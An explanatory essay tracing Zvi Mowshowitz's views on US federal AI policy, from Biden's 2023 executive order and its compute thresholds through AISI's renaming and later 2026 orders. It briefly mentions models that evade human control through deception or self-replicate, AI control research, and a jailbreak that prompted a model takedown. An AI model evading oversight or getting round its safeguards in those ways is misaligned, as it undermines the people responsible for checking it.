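# Zvi Mowshowitz on US federal AI policy, from the Biden executive order to Trump

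## The October 2023 Biden executive order

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who covers artificial intelligence on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He worked in finance and competitive gaming before founding Balsa Research, a think tank that has argued for making it easier to build housing and for repealing the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between US ports for American vessels. When a government publishes a long document on AI, he tends to read all of it and comment clause by clause, partly so that his readers don't have to read it themselves and partly to judge it.

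Mowshowitz's verdicts start from his belief that advanced AI could kill everyone. In this debate, existential risk means the risk of AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), he wrote that racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and putting it in everyone's hands at once would very reliably leave no humans alive. He sorts the people he argues with into "the worried" and "the unworried" by how they view that prospect.

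On most other subjects he distrusts regulation. In the same post he wrote that rules that start small and grow are "strangling much of our civilization", citing the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires environmental reviews of federal projects, and institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects. He told the critics of AI regulation that he would gladly side with them on almost any other issue. On EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023), he suggested to the host Russ Roberts that few people combine these views because they assume one must be either for technological progress or against it, and that the argument about extinction stays shallow as a result.

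### What the order did

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It can set deadlines for them, redirect their staff and tell them how to use powers they already hold. It cannot make new law, and it can place duties on private companies only where an act of Congress allows it.

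Those limits shaped the text. The order's definition of "agency" leaves out the independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage the Federal Trade Commission to consider new competition rules. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make AI developers report to the government. He used emergency economic powers for cloud providers. A later president can also revoke such an order without Congress, as Donald Trump did with this one on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

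Mowshowitz read the order, which is a little under 20,000 words long, on 31 October. In *On the Executive Order* (2023) he concluded that it "mostly demands a lot of reports, almost entirely from within the government". Officials would write reports, other officials would respond with more reports, and the results might eventually become rules. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to launch an initiative to create guidance for evaluating dangerous capabilities, a delay he thought unfortunate but not unreasonable. He found mostly talk on workers, privacy and civil rights, and a request to work out how to watermark AI-generated content, with the clear expectation that watermarks would later be required. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, likewise classifies the order as applying mainly to government.

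A few provisions had more substance. The immigration section told agencies to streamline visas for people with AI skills. Mowshowitz wanted the same for every skilled field, although he acknowledged that it would speed up AI development. Another section tightened the screening of synthetic DNA orders to make it harder for customers to buy the DNA needed to make a pathogen. He called this clearly good and worth doing even if nobody ever built another AI system.

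The rest of the order's substance was in section 4.2, which Mowshowitz considered the most important part. The White House fact sheet had described this section without giving its numbers. The section required the Commerce Department to collect information from three groups.

- **Developers** of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities, had to report their training plans and their security measures. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour.
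- **Owners of large computing clusters** had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.
- **Cloud providers** faced a proposed rule, which Commerce had still to write, under which they would report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. Their foreign resellers would have to verify customers' identities, much as banks do.

### The compute thresholds

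Until Commerce worked out something better, the order used compute thresholds to decide which models and clusters were large enough for the legal duty to apply. The thresholds were amounts of computing, measured in operations, or single arithmetic steps. Specialists usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), but the order counted integer operations too.

The order's reporting requirements covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. They also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data centre, were connected by fast links, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

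George Mathew, one of several people whose calculations Mowshowitz quoted, worked out how the numbers fit together. A cluster exactly at its own threshold would reach the general model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, took about 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train. The same cluster would get through that in

3.14 × 10^23 ÷ 10^20 = 3,140 seconds, or about 52 minutes.

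It would pass the biological threshold in under 17 minutes. These times assume every chip runs at its theoretical maximum, which chips do not reach in real training runs. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the 12 days would become 29.

Few organisations were close to these figures in 2023. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, put the cluster threshold at roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and knew of no public information about a cluster that size. A rough outside estimate for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was 10^25 operations, perhaps 10^26. Mowshowitz thought that probably no existing model qualified, though GPT-4 just might, and that the next generation plausibly would.

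He thought the thresholds were well chosen, on both technical and political grounds. In his view, any model that crossed 10^26 and improved on its predecessors would pose substantial existential risk, so the government should know about it. He thought a lower threshold would have looked unreasonable and met more resistance, while a higher one would have covered too little, though he accepted that there was a real risk the threshold was too high. He also repeatedly noted that companies could still train models above the threshold, provided they told the government what they were doing and what precautions they were taking. Advocates of a pause in AI development wanted instead to ban all training above a set threshold.

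Mowshowitz argued in *Reactions to the Executive Order* that the government might one day need to lower the threshold, even as computers get cheaper, because better training methods will make a system trained with the same 10^26 operations more capable and more dangerous. Computing is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is a weakness of the threshold. The order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 provides for a government benchmark of capabilities, which NYU Stern's commentary *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) rates a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's order. A good benchmark may be hard to find, though. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, bet that officials would fail to agree on anything better than 10^26.

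### Faults he found in the text

Mowshowitz's main complaint was that the order's definition of AI was both too narrow and too broad. The definition, taken from a 2020 statute, covers any machine-based system that predicts, recommends or decides things affecting a real or virtual environment, in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". It might exclude a system that generates its own objectives, which is close to what he fears most, and he was unsure whether it covered the image generator DALL-E. It might well include an automatic toilet flusher. He asked GPT-4 for a better definition and rated its answer above the government's.

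Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive and one of the order's fiercest opponents, made part of the same complaint. In Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, he objected that the definition covers a 1981 spreadsheet that issues buy and sell advice from stock quotes. He added that Congress wrote the wording for a spending bill meant to foster AI, where its breadth did little damage. The breadth probably did little damage in the reporting requirements either, because their threshold was 10^26 operations, which no spreadsheet reaches. It mattered more in the many sections that told agencies to manage "AI" in general.

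Mowshowitz thought the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was mostly excellent. He especially liked that it covered models somebody "could easily" modify to become dangerous, since safeguards on a released model may not last. His only real reservation was the requirement that a model have "at least tens of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside it). He read this as a minimum of 20 billion and wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models would follow. He thought a 13-billion-parameter model might well become dangerous in time, so he would have said only that such models typically have tens of billions of parameters.

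He also disliked the order's use of the Defense Production Act, and in the companion post he called it "terrible" that presidents keep invoking it. He did not say what Biden should have used instead. The duty on developers, his favourite part of the order, would have had no legal basis without that Act or a new law.

Two omissions also bothered him. The opening statement of purpose mentions threats to national security but not existential risk, though he thought the testing provisions implied it. The detailed clauses come closer to mentioning it. The definition of a dangerous model includes one that can evade human control through deception, and the interim reporting rules cover any test results developers have on self-replication. He also regretted that China was missing from the foreign partners named for cooperation, as far as he could tell because nobody in Washington had contacted it.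 The order's principles do, however, mention promoting AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors".

### Who should be glad

Mowshowitz argued that people's reactions to the order should depend on what they wanted and feared. In his view, people who wanted no regulation of AI for many years and had no worries about frontier models (those at or near the most capable level at the time) should be sorry that Biden had signed it. People who wanted government action within a few years, or who feared existential risk, should be glad, as he was. Because the order contained so few strong immediate measures, people who had hoped for them should be disappointed and people who had dreaded them should be relieved.

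The test values the order by what later policy might build on it. One reader of the companion post argued this well, pointing out that fire-safety rules for restaurants are easy to write when the law already defines a restaurant. Until October 2023, federal policy had hardly any such definitions for model weights, training runs or compute thresholds. On this view, the order's achievement was to supply them, even if it did little with them. This also made the order's value depend on later decisions by people who might not share Biden's aims.

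### The critics

Sinofsky saw the order as a clear case of regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep rivals out. He asked readers to imagine that the government had limited the size of databases in the 1970s, with IBM helping to write the limits and small firms unable to afford compliance. He believed that today's incumbents had supplied the ideas for Biden's order through their lobbyists. Mowshowitz did not see how the order would burden newcomers. A firm that reaches the reporting threshold has already paid for an enormous amount of computing, and he challenged anyone to name a hard part of the report. He also pointed out that Bindu Reddy, the head of Abacus AI and an opponent of regulation, had judged the order, if anything, bad for OpenAI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers who favour open AI development, found it mildly good for openness, mainly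 because it required no licences.

Will Rinehart, a policy analyst cited in From the New World's *AI 2027*, later estimated that the Commerce Department's reporting rule might take a business up to 1,140 hours. That is more than half a year of one person's work, and more than the quick email Mowshowitz sometimes joked about. At an assumed $200 an hour, it comes to $228,000, or about half of one per cent of a $50 million training run. Mowshowitz was right that this is a small sum for the firms the thresholds were aimed at. The newsletter has a different complaint, which is about dozens of such rules piling up on thousands of companies.

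Mowshowitz respected this slippery-slope objection most. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned of "death by a thousand cuts" as agencies turned voluntary guidelines into rules. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued that small companies would eventually hit a fixed threshold as computers grew more powerful, and that reporting duties tend to grow heavier. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) reproduced a similar point from the investor Paul Graham, that the government was on its way to regulating private computing at an exponential rate.

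Mowshowitz conceded that such arguments are usually valid and that this was the correct reason to worry about the order. He thought a bad ratchet was possible but did not expect one. If developers still only had to tell the government what they were doing, the maker of an obviously safe system could comply in a few lines. He rejected the alternative, which as far as he could see was to do nothing indefinitely.

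Ng and others proposed regulating applications, such as medical software, rather than the underlying technology. Mowshowitz thought this would fail for very capable systems. He argued that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people will use it for whatever it can do, regardless of the rules. Policing applications would also require checking every instruction anyone gives to any general-purpose model, which he considered far more intrusive than monitoring a handful of giant training runs. His argument is strongest for openly released models and less conclusive for models that stay on a company's servers, where the company can already monitor use.

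Commenters on Mowshowitz's blog challenged him on whether the order would ratchet up into heavier regulation. One called this "a guarantee". Another asked why opponents should wait until the rules were heavy before fighting them, since people worried about extinction do not wait for AI to become dangerous before they object. The comparison is fair, and his own post had partly conceded it. He hoped that the reports would lead to real requirements, said he would favour a ban on open models too dangerous to release, and wrote that "the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is the point". Critics who were not worried about extinction were therefore right about where people like him wanted policy to go, though they exaggerated what the order itself contained and disagreed with him about whether such a policy would be good.

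Learning what the order contained did not necessarily reassure its critics. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, had feared it would create new agencies, and Mowshowitz hoped he would relax on learning that it mostly called for reports. Five months later, Chilson (2024) testified against the order before a House subcommittee in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*.

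A few objections did not concern overreach. *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order* (2023), an email that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on the blog Marginal Revolution, argued that the order would speed AI up by encouraging OpenAI's competitors, spurring research into more efficient training and signalling that capabilities matter. Mowshowitz was baffled by the idea that any of this would change what anyone did. He agreed that the order would increase the government's own use of AI, but he did not mind. Three weeks after his posts, Brookings' *How the White House's AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) argued that a federal list of the largest clusters and the security around the best models would be a valuable target for foreign spies. This objection was more awkward for Mowshowitz, who had treated the burden of reporting almost entirely as paperwork.

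Others thought the order too weak. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, praised it as a start in *First take on the White House Executive Order on AI*. But he noted that a company could still release a product after its tests revealed clear dangers, as long as it had told the government. He wanted something like the approval process for new drugs, with independent scientists weighing benefits against risks. Mowshowitz thought that "a good start that doesn't go far enough" was exactly right from Marcus's perspective.

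On LessWrong, a forum where Mowshowitz also publishes, a reader called the 10^26 threshold "unreasonably high". Drawing on Mowshowitz's own defence of the rule, the reader argued that if reporting is such a small burden and the knowledge is so valuable, the government should collect it from many more developers. Mowshowitz replied that a rule that immediately covered firms beyond the major labs would have provoked a much worse reaction, and that the Biden administration would have been hard to persuade, though he added that he might be wrong. His view has some support, since one startup founder pledged at least $100,000 towards lawsuits against the rule even though it then applied to almost nobody.

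The remaining fear was that the order would replace stronger action. A commenter on Mowshowitz's first post expected AI companies to tell the public that they were already regulated, and thought small extra requirements were the wrong tool for a danger that can't be reduced bit by bit. Mowshowitz himself had warned that people might mistake the order for real action and let it displace other measures. He didn't estimate how likely that was, and he was still happy with the order.

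## The revocation of the order and the US AI Safety Institute

The Republican Party promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation. Trump did so hours after returning to office on 20 January 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) called this "a symbolic mark" on the future of AI. The practical effect was less clear, because agencies had spent almost fifteen months carrying out the order, and the reports and guidance they had finished still existed. On 23 January Trump signed a second order. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it required White House staff to find anything done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy of promoting American AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

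The main requirement that lapsed was developers' duty to report large training runs and safety tests. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation halted such requirements immediately. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office, so no regulation kept the duty in force.

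Mowshowitz valued the compute threshold more than any other part of the order. In *AI #100* (2025), his weekly post from just after the inauguration, he noted that revoking an order does not automatically undo the rules made under it. But he had seen several people claim that the threshold would not survive, because it was the only part agencies had not implemented. If so, he wrote, the country would have a greater need for state laws, and he would consider the case for leaving AI to the federal government to have been tested and found wrong.

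Those people were right about the threshold. His conclusion went a little too far, since the revocation showed only that one president can cancel another's order, which was already clear when Biden signed it. Congress could have passed a statute, which would have been much harder to undo. Still, anyone who told the states to wait for Washington was asking them to rely on a rule that a new president could revoke immediately.

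### What the institute was

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) survived the revocation. It was a small body with an initial budget of about $10 million inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Its staff tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and wrote voluntary guidelines. It worked by agreement with companies and could not fine them, block a release or demand access to a model. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release.

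Accounts differ on whether Biden's order created the institute. Bloomberg Government's wording, that the order "prompted" its creation, is roughly right. The order gave NIST a list of tasks without mentioning an AI Safety Institute, and two days after Biden signed it, the Commerce Department announced the institute to do much of that work. The institute's existence therefore did not depend on the order, and Fortune (2025) reported that the revocation had not abolished it. But no statute established the institute either, so its future depended on whoever ran the department.

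The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, resigned in early February 2025, and its staff lost their places in the US delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

### The job cuts of February 2025

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. Fortune put the number at up to 500 of about 3,400 staff. Probationary employees are people the government has recently hired, transferred or, in some cases, promoted, and they are much easier to fire than other civil servants. Because the institute was barely a year old, nearly everyone who worked there was on probation.

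Mowshowitz responded in *AI #104* (2025), under a heading that called the firings "completely insane". He wrote that governments have to trade some AI capability for some safety, and that the Trump administration had made clear it would not give up even a little capability for a lot of safety. He disagreed with that position but could understand it, up to a point. However, he argued that someone who held it would look for policies that served both aims, and that keeping the institute was one such policy. In his view, the institute helped companies run better voluntary tests, showed the government what was coming, and helped agencies use AI themselves. Keeping it, even under different leaders, was his "red line" between a trade-off he strongly disliked and "some people just want to watch the world burn".

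He thought the country would lose its main source of official AI expertise and its only means of testing models where classified information was involved. Private testers, for example, cannot easily find out whether a model helps with nuclear weapons design, because they aren't allowed to know the right answers. The same firings threatened the NIST staff working to revive American chip manufacturing, a revival the administration said it wanted. He also pointed out that firing the officials who approve medical devices that use AI would make approval harder to get, since the devices would still need it.

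He thought Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), disliked the government having employees at all and was firing these ones because they were new. He didn't think hostility to AI safety explained the plan. Others objected on national security grounds. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Fortune that the cuts would be "a gift to China". A former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that an allergy to the word "safety" might do no harm in the short term, but warned about losing sight of what the most powerful models could do.

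Mowshowitz asked his readers to do whatever they could, especially those who were not typical AI safety advocates. Some of his LessWrong readers thought even this might backfire. One passed on advice from a friend at the institute that the right people were already talking and that it was better to keep the effort controlled. According to another message, a burst of support from people worried about extinction could mark the institute as "a safety thing that should be killed".

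Another part of the same post is in tension with his defence of the institute. Discussing a new set of reasoning puzzles for AI, he wrote that he was losing faith in such benchmarks because they "don't convince policymakers. At all." If officials ignore test results, a government testing body is worth much less. He could reply that officials take confidential tests by the government's own staff more seriously than public rankings, but he did not make that argument there.

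### What happened to the staff, and Dean Ball's defence

The threat of a mass firing at the institute "did not come to fruition", as Dean Ball, not yet a White House adviser, wrote in *On the US AI Safety Institute* in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He explained that the threat came from a memo the government's personnel office issued on Trump's first day, which suggested that agencies consider firing probationary staff. The office later added a paragraph saying that it was not directing them to do so. More than a year later, Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) described federal security teams as "gutted by DOGE". Both accounts could be accurate, since an office can avoid a mass firing and still lose people, as the institute lost its director.

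Ball also thought the government should keep the institute and give it more money, but he addressed his argument to Republicans. He blamed the Biden administration for stretching "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction. When Google's Gemini produced pictures of black Founding Fathers and Asian Nazis, critics could fairly trace the results to "AI safety policy". Many people in Washington therefore assumed, mistakenly in Ball's view, that the institute existed to make AI "woke" or to censor it. He said most of the institute's staff came from the camp that worries about catastrophes and has little interest in policing bias, and he knew of nothing the institute had published that he would call woke. He thought the description, if anything, fitted its parent agency, NIST.

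Ball cited the companies' own documents in reply to those who called the dangers science fiction. OpenAI had just written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had written that its next model might well need stronger safeguards. Anyone who dismissed the risk had to explain why both firms were wrong or lying.

Ball and Mowshowitz agreed on what to do but valued the institute for different reasons. Ball liked that it had no regulatory power, which removed most of his worries about government overreach. He imagined it eventually producing tests that would help a hospital, for example, decide whether an AI system was reliable enough to handle its paperwork. Mowshowitz wanted the government to understand frontier models so that it could one day act on what it learned. A sceptical Republican had better reason to trust Ball's version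 of the institute, but also some reason to suspect that it would eventually become Mowshowitz's.

### From AISI to CAISI

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned new name and a draft announcement that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The US Department of Commerce presented the new name as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The centre would stay inside NIST and act as the industry's main point of contact for testing. According to Broadband Breakfast (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and on AI systems made by foreign adversaries.

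Mowshowitz found it hard to say whether this was the end of the institute or a tactical change to calm people such as Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI. He thought the listed tasks were remarkably similar to the old ones, despite the language about innovation. He mainly objected that the centre would look for hidden backdoors and malign influence only in adversaries' models. American models could have such flaws too, and he considered testing them after release the bare minimum. He allowed that Lutnick might agree and might have chosen the wording because it sounded patriotic.

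Four months earlier, when Britain renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, Mowshowitz had warned that people tend to change the reality to fit a new name. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, interpreted the American renaming as a real change in priorities, from reducing long-term risks to speed and global competitiveness. But in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said that support from both parties had preserved the same core mission "under a new name".

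Later events mostly support MacKenzie's view. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provided for testing before and after release, which addressed much of Mowshowitz's objection. But testing still required the companies' consent, and the centre remained very small.

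### The White House changes its mind

The administration was swayed by Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to let them repair their systems first. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it on two simulated computer networks. The model broke through the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had beaten before, in three of ten. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that April than in the previous 15 months combined.

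Officials who had treated regulation as unthinkable now talked about reviewing models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* relayed reports that the White House was considering a formal government process, perhaps similar to Britain's. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the change but thought the early proposals were terrible. He blamed the people now drafting rules for having refused to think about them for three years.

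He also wrote that Mythos had surprised the government largely because CAISI was "a $15 million pilot program". Someone had proposed $84 million, and he wanted a lot more. A draft House bill later proposed authorising $100 million a year. His own evidence suggests limits to how much more money would have helped, though a larger centre would plausibly have been better prepared. The British institute, which he admired, had first tested an early version of Mythos that was substantially weaker than the one Anthropic later supplied.

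By May, officials were fighting over who should do the testing. The White House's cyber office wanted a large new centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and the Commerce Department objected. The dispute was bitter enough that Commerce's announcement of its new testing agreements disappeared from the web. Neil Chilson, the critic of Biden's order, sided with Commerce, recalling that the security agencies had once opposed strong encryption and pressed for government backdoors.

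Mowshowitz thought neither the intelligence agencies nor Commerce was a safe choice. He feared that the agencies would use control over AI to concentrate power and would never give it back, while Commerce seemed to him too concerned with things like the business models of regional banks. He had little sympathy for Sacks, who complained that the agencies were exploiting a crisis. He wrote that the administration should have built up the industry-friendly Commerce version while it had the chance. He had made the same argument in *AI #104*, but it was stronger now because the harm from a weak civilian institute was no longer hypothetical, as it had been in 2025.

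### The order of June 2026

In May, Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on model reviews because he worried that the policy would weaken America's technological lead. Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a similar order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under this order, the National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Developers of models that crossed a secret threshold could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

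The earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks, who had already left the White House, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary. The order also states that the section does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models. Just Security's commentary *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that this clause ruled out "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

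Mowshowitz thought the clause had no effect. He argued that no company with a frontier model could safely refuse to take part, so Trump had created a licensing system while promising not to. He warned that officials could abuse it by stalling a release, demanding unrelated concessions, or deciding which firms got early access. The scheme gave intelligence officials a role that he wanted CAISI to have, covered only cyber threats, and did little about dangerous models that a company used internally. It also rested on one president's order, and Mowshowitz asked what the next president would do with it.

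Mowshowitz still preferred the order to nothing, and wanted Congress to turn it into law soon. Ball, who shared many of his worries, called the order a small to medium-sized mistake. Ball could not see what intelligence officers would do in 30 days to make a model safer, and he objected that researchers without security clearances might not know whether the rules covered their own work. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, was glad of the order but, like Mowshowitz, wanted a civilian agency to run the tests.

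His judgement depends heavily on the only alternative being to do nothing. He believed a better one had once existed in the parts of Biden's order on frontier models and in SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, because the people who drafted them had debated the clauses with the worst abuses in mind. Biden's order had required companies to tell the government about their models, while Trump's asked them to hand the models over first, under rules that the public could not read. Critics who had warned in 2023 that federal control would grow were right, but the reporting rule did not cause that growth, since Trump had already revoked it when Mythos appeared.

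### The government takes a model offline

The White House was interfering with releases before the June order. In May, Mowshowitz wrote that it was refusing to let Anthropic give more organisations access to Mythos. One explanation was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users, but the company's Logan Graham said computing power had never been the limit. Mowshowitz also believed, without much confidence, that the White House was blocking access for Germany and other allies, largely out of spite.

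Within weeks, the government took a more drastic step. On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* described as significantly more capable than the company's earlier public models. Three days later, the Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. Mowshowitz (2026) explained in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* that this barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it shut off both models for everyone.

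The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon had found. In a statement quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, Anthropic said that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Mowshowitz reported in *The Once And Future Fable #2* (2026) that the government accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Based on press accounts, he took this to mean that the company had asked for details instead of rushing to take the model down within 90 minutes.

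He thought the episode "about as stupid as it could have been". He argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that every day without the models hurt the people defending computer systems and made the world less willing to trust American AI. But he also thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. Ball was baffled that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop Britain from using America's best models.

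The takedown supports Mowshowitz's view that the promise in the June order was worth little, because the promise limited only what the order authorised, and Commerce used a different power ten days later. The takedown also complicates the case for civilian control, because Commerce, not the intelligence agencies, cut off the model. Moving the tests to CAISI would not by itself have prevented this. Expert testers could have told Lutnick whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, but he could still have ignored them.

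Fable was available again by 2 July, when Kahn (2026) called US AI policy "still a mess" in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*. OpenAI released its three GPT-5.6 models to the wider public that month, after giving the government a preview that officials had required.

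## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 actions it wanted federal agencies to take. Trump had asked for the plan in January, in the order that set his own AI policy after he revoked Biden's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60*, he assigned it to his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks. The plan has three "pillars": faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centres and power lines, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. The plan is not binding by itself, but Trump also signed three executive orders to start carrying it out. Xiao's *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025) lists their subjects as federal procurement, infrastructure and technology exports.

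In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz wrote that he found the plan helpful. After the job cuts and speeches of the previous six months, he had been "very worried this would be net destructive." Others were just as surprised, including the AI policy newsletter Transformer, which wrote in *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* that it had expected a plan without even lip service to AI's risks.

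Mowshowitz judged the plan's proposals separately from its rhetoric. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI and promises that winning it will bring a golden age. He noted that the plan uses "will" and not "can", as if nothing could go wrong. He tried to ignore such passages unless they affected a proposal, and asked of each proposal whether the country would be better off if agencies carried it out. He usually thought it would. His most common complaints were that a measure was too weak or that something important was missing.

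### The provisions he praised

The plan recommended a federal research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it misbehaves) and resistance to attack. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised to find this in the plan. The administration wanted the research because the government can't use AI it can't rely on. He was glad the administration considered the research vital to winning the race, though he thought it did not see that the AIs themselves were most likely to win. He was less sure it meant what it wrote about science, since it was making deep cuts to university research.

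Mowshowitz called it "excellent" that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. But he wanted to know how the government would make sure it tested models before release, and what it would do if it found something. A week later, in *The Week in AI Governance*, he quoted a summary saying that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had described the centre's new job as developing technical standards of measurement, in contrast to "vague notions" of safety. Mowshowitz thought the centre could do useful work on those terms, but he expected officials to treat any danger they could not yet measure as if it did not exist.

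The government had still not decided how to respond to a bad result when it forced Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that officials made the decision without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

On biosecurity, the plan recommended that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and that suppliers share data to catch fraudulent or malicious customers. Mowshowitz had liked the similar section of Biden's order, and he considered biological risk the biggest practical danger in the near term. He thought the measures were insufficient ("Oh, hell no") but would help a great deal.

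The section on chip exports surprised Mowshowitz most, given what else the administration was doing. The United States restricts sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. The plan recommended exploring ways to check where a chip is, so that officials could tell if a buyer had moved it to China. It also recommended new controls on chipmaking equipment and a joint effort by the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies to enforce the export rules. Mowshowitz welcomed these recommendations, writing "Bravo".

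Mowshowitz became less positive within a week, when he read that Kratsios was less concerned about smuggled chips than about Chinese front companies using legally exported ones. He compared this to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. Systems built on Nvidia's advanced B200 chips, which US rules barred from export to China, cost only about 50 per cent more there, which suggested that smugglers were bringing in a lot of them. His concern about smuggling gained support in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and others with smuggling more than $2.5 billion worth of chips to China.

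### What he doubted and what was missing

Mowshowitz thought the proposal for "full-stack AI export packages" was deeply confused. These packages would bundle chips, cloud services, models and applications. Trump's export order invited groups of companies to propose them and request federal financing. Sacks and Kratsios argued that if America did not supply the world with its stack, a rival would. Mowshowitz replied that no such stack existed, because almost any model will run on almost any advanced chip and a customer can switch "on an hour's notice". As far as he could tell, the proposal came down to selling chips to allies under security rules. He did not object to that, but the proposal did not specify which allies or how many chips.

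One of his readers called the claim about switching "heavily overstated", because developers tune their software closely to Nvidia's chips and would need years to replace it. The reader was probably right about the software, but Mowshowitz's other argument, that China had hardly any chips to export, did not depend on easy switching. He quoted estimates from the research group Epoch AI that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips legally reached China.

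He also questioned the plan's preference for open models, whose weights anyone can download. He could not tell whether the plan was meant to encourage small businesses to adopt AI of any kind or to choose open models over closed ones. He would welcome the first, but he thought closed models were better and the right choice for most businesses. China was strongest in open models, so steering customers away from OpenAI or Anthropic might also send them to DeepSeek or Kimi. And no one could guarantee that an open model was "founded on American values", as the plan put it, because anyone who downloads a model can change it. In 2026, the White House's scheme for reviewing models before release left out open models, according to Techdirt.

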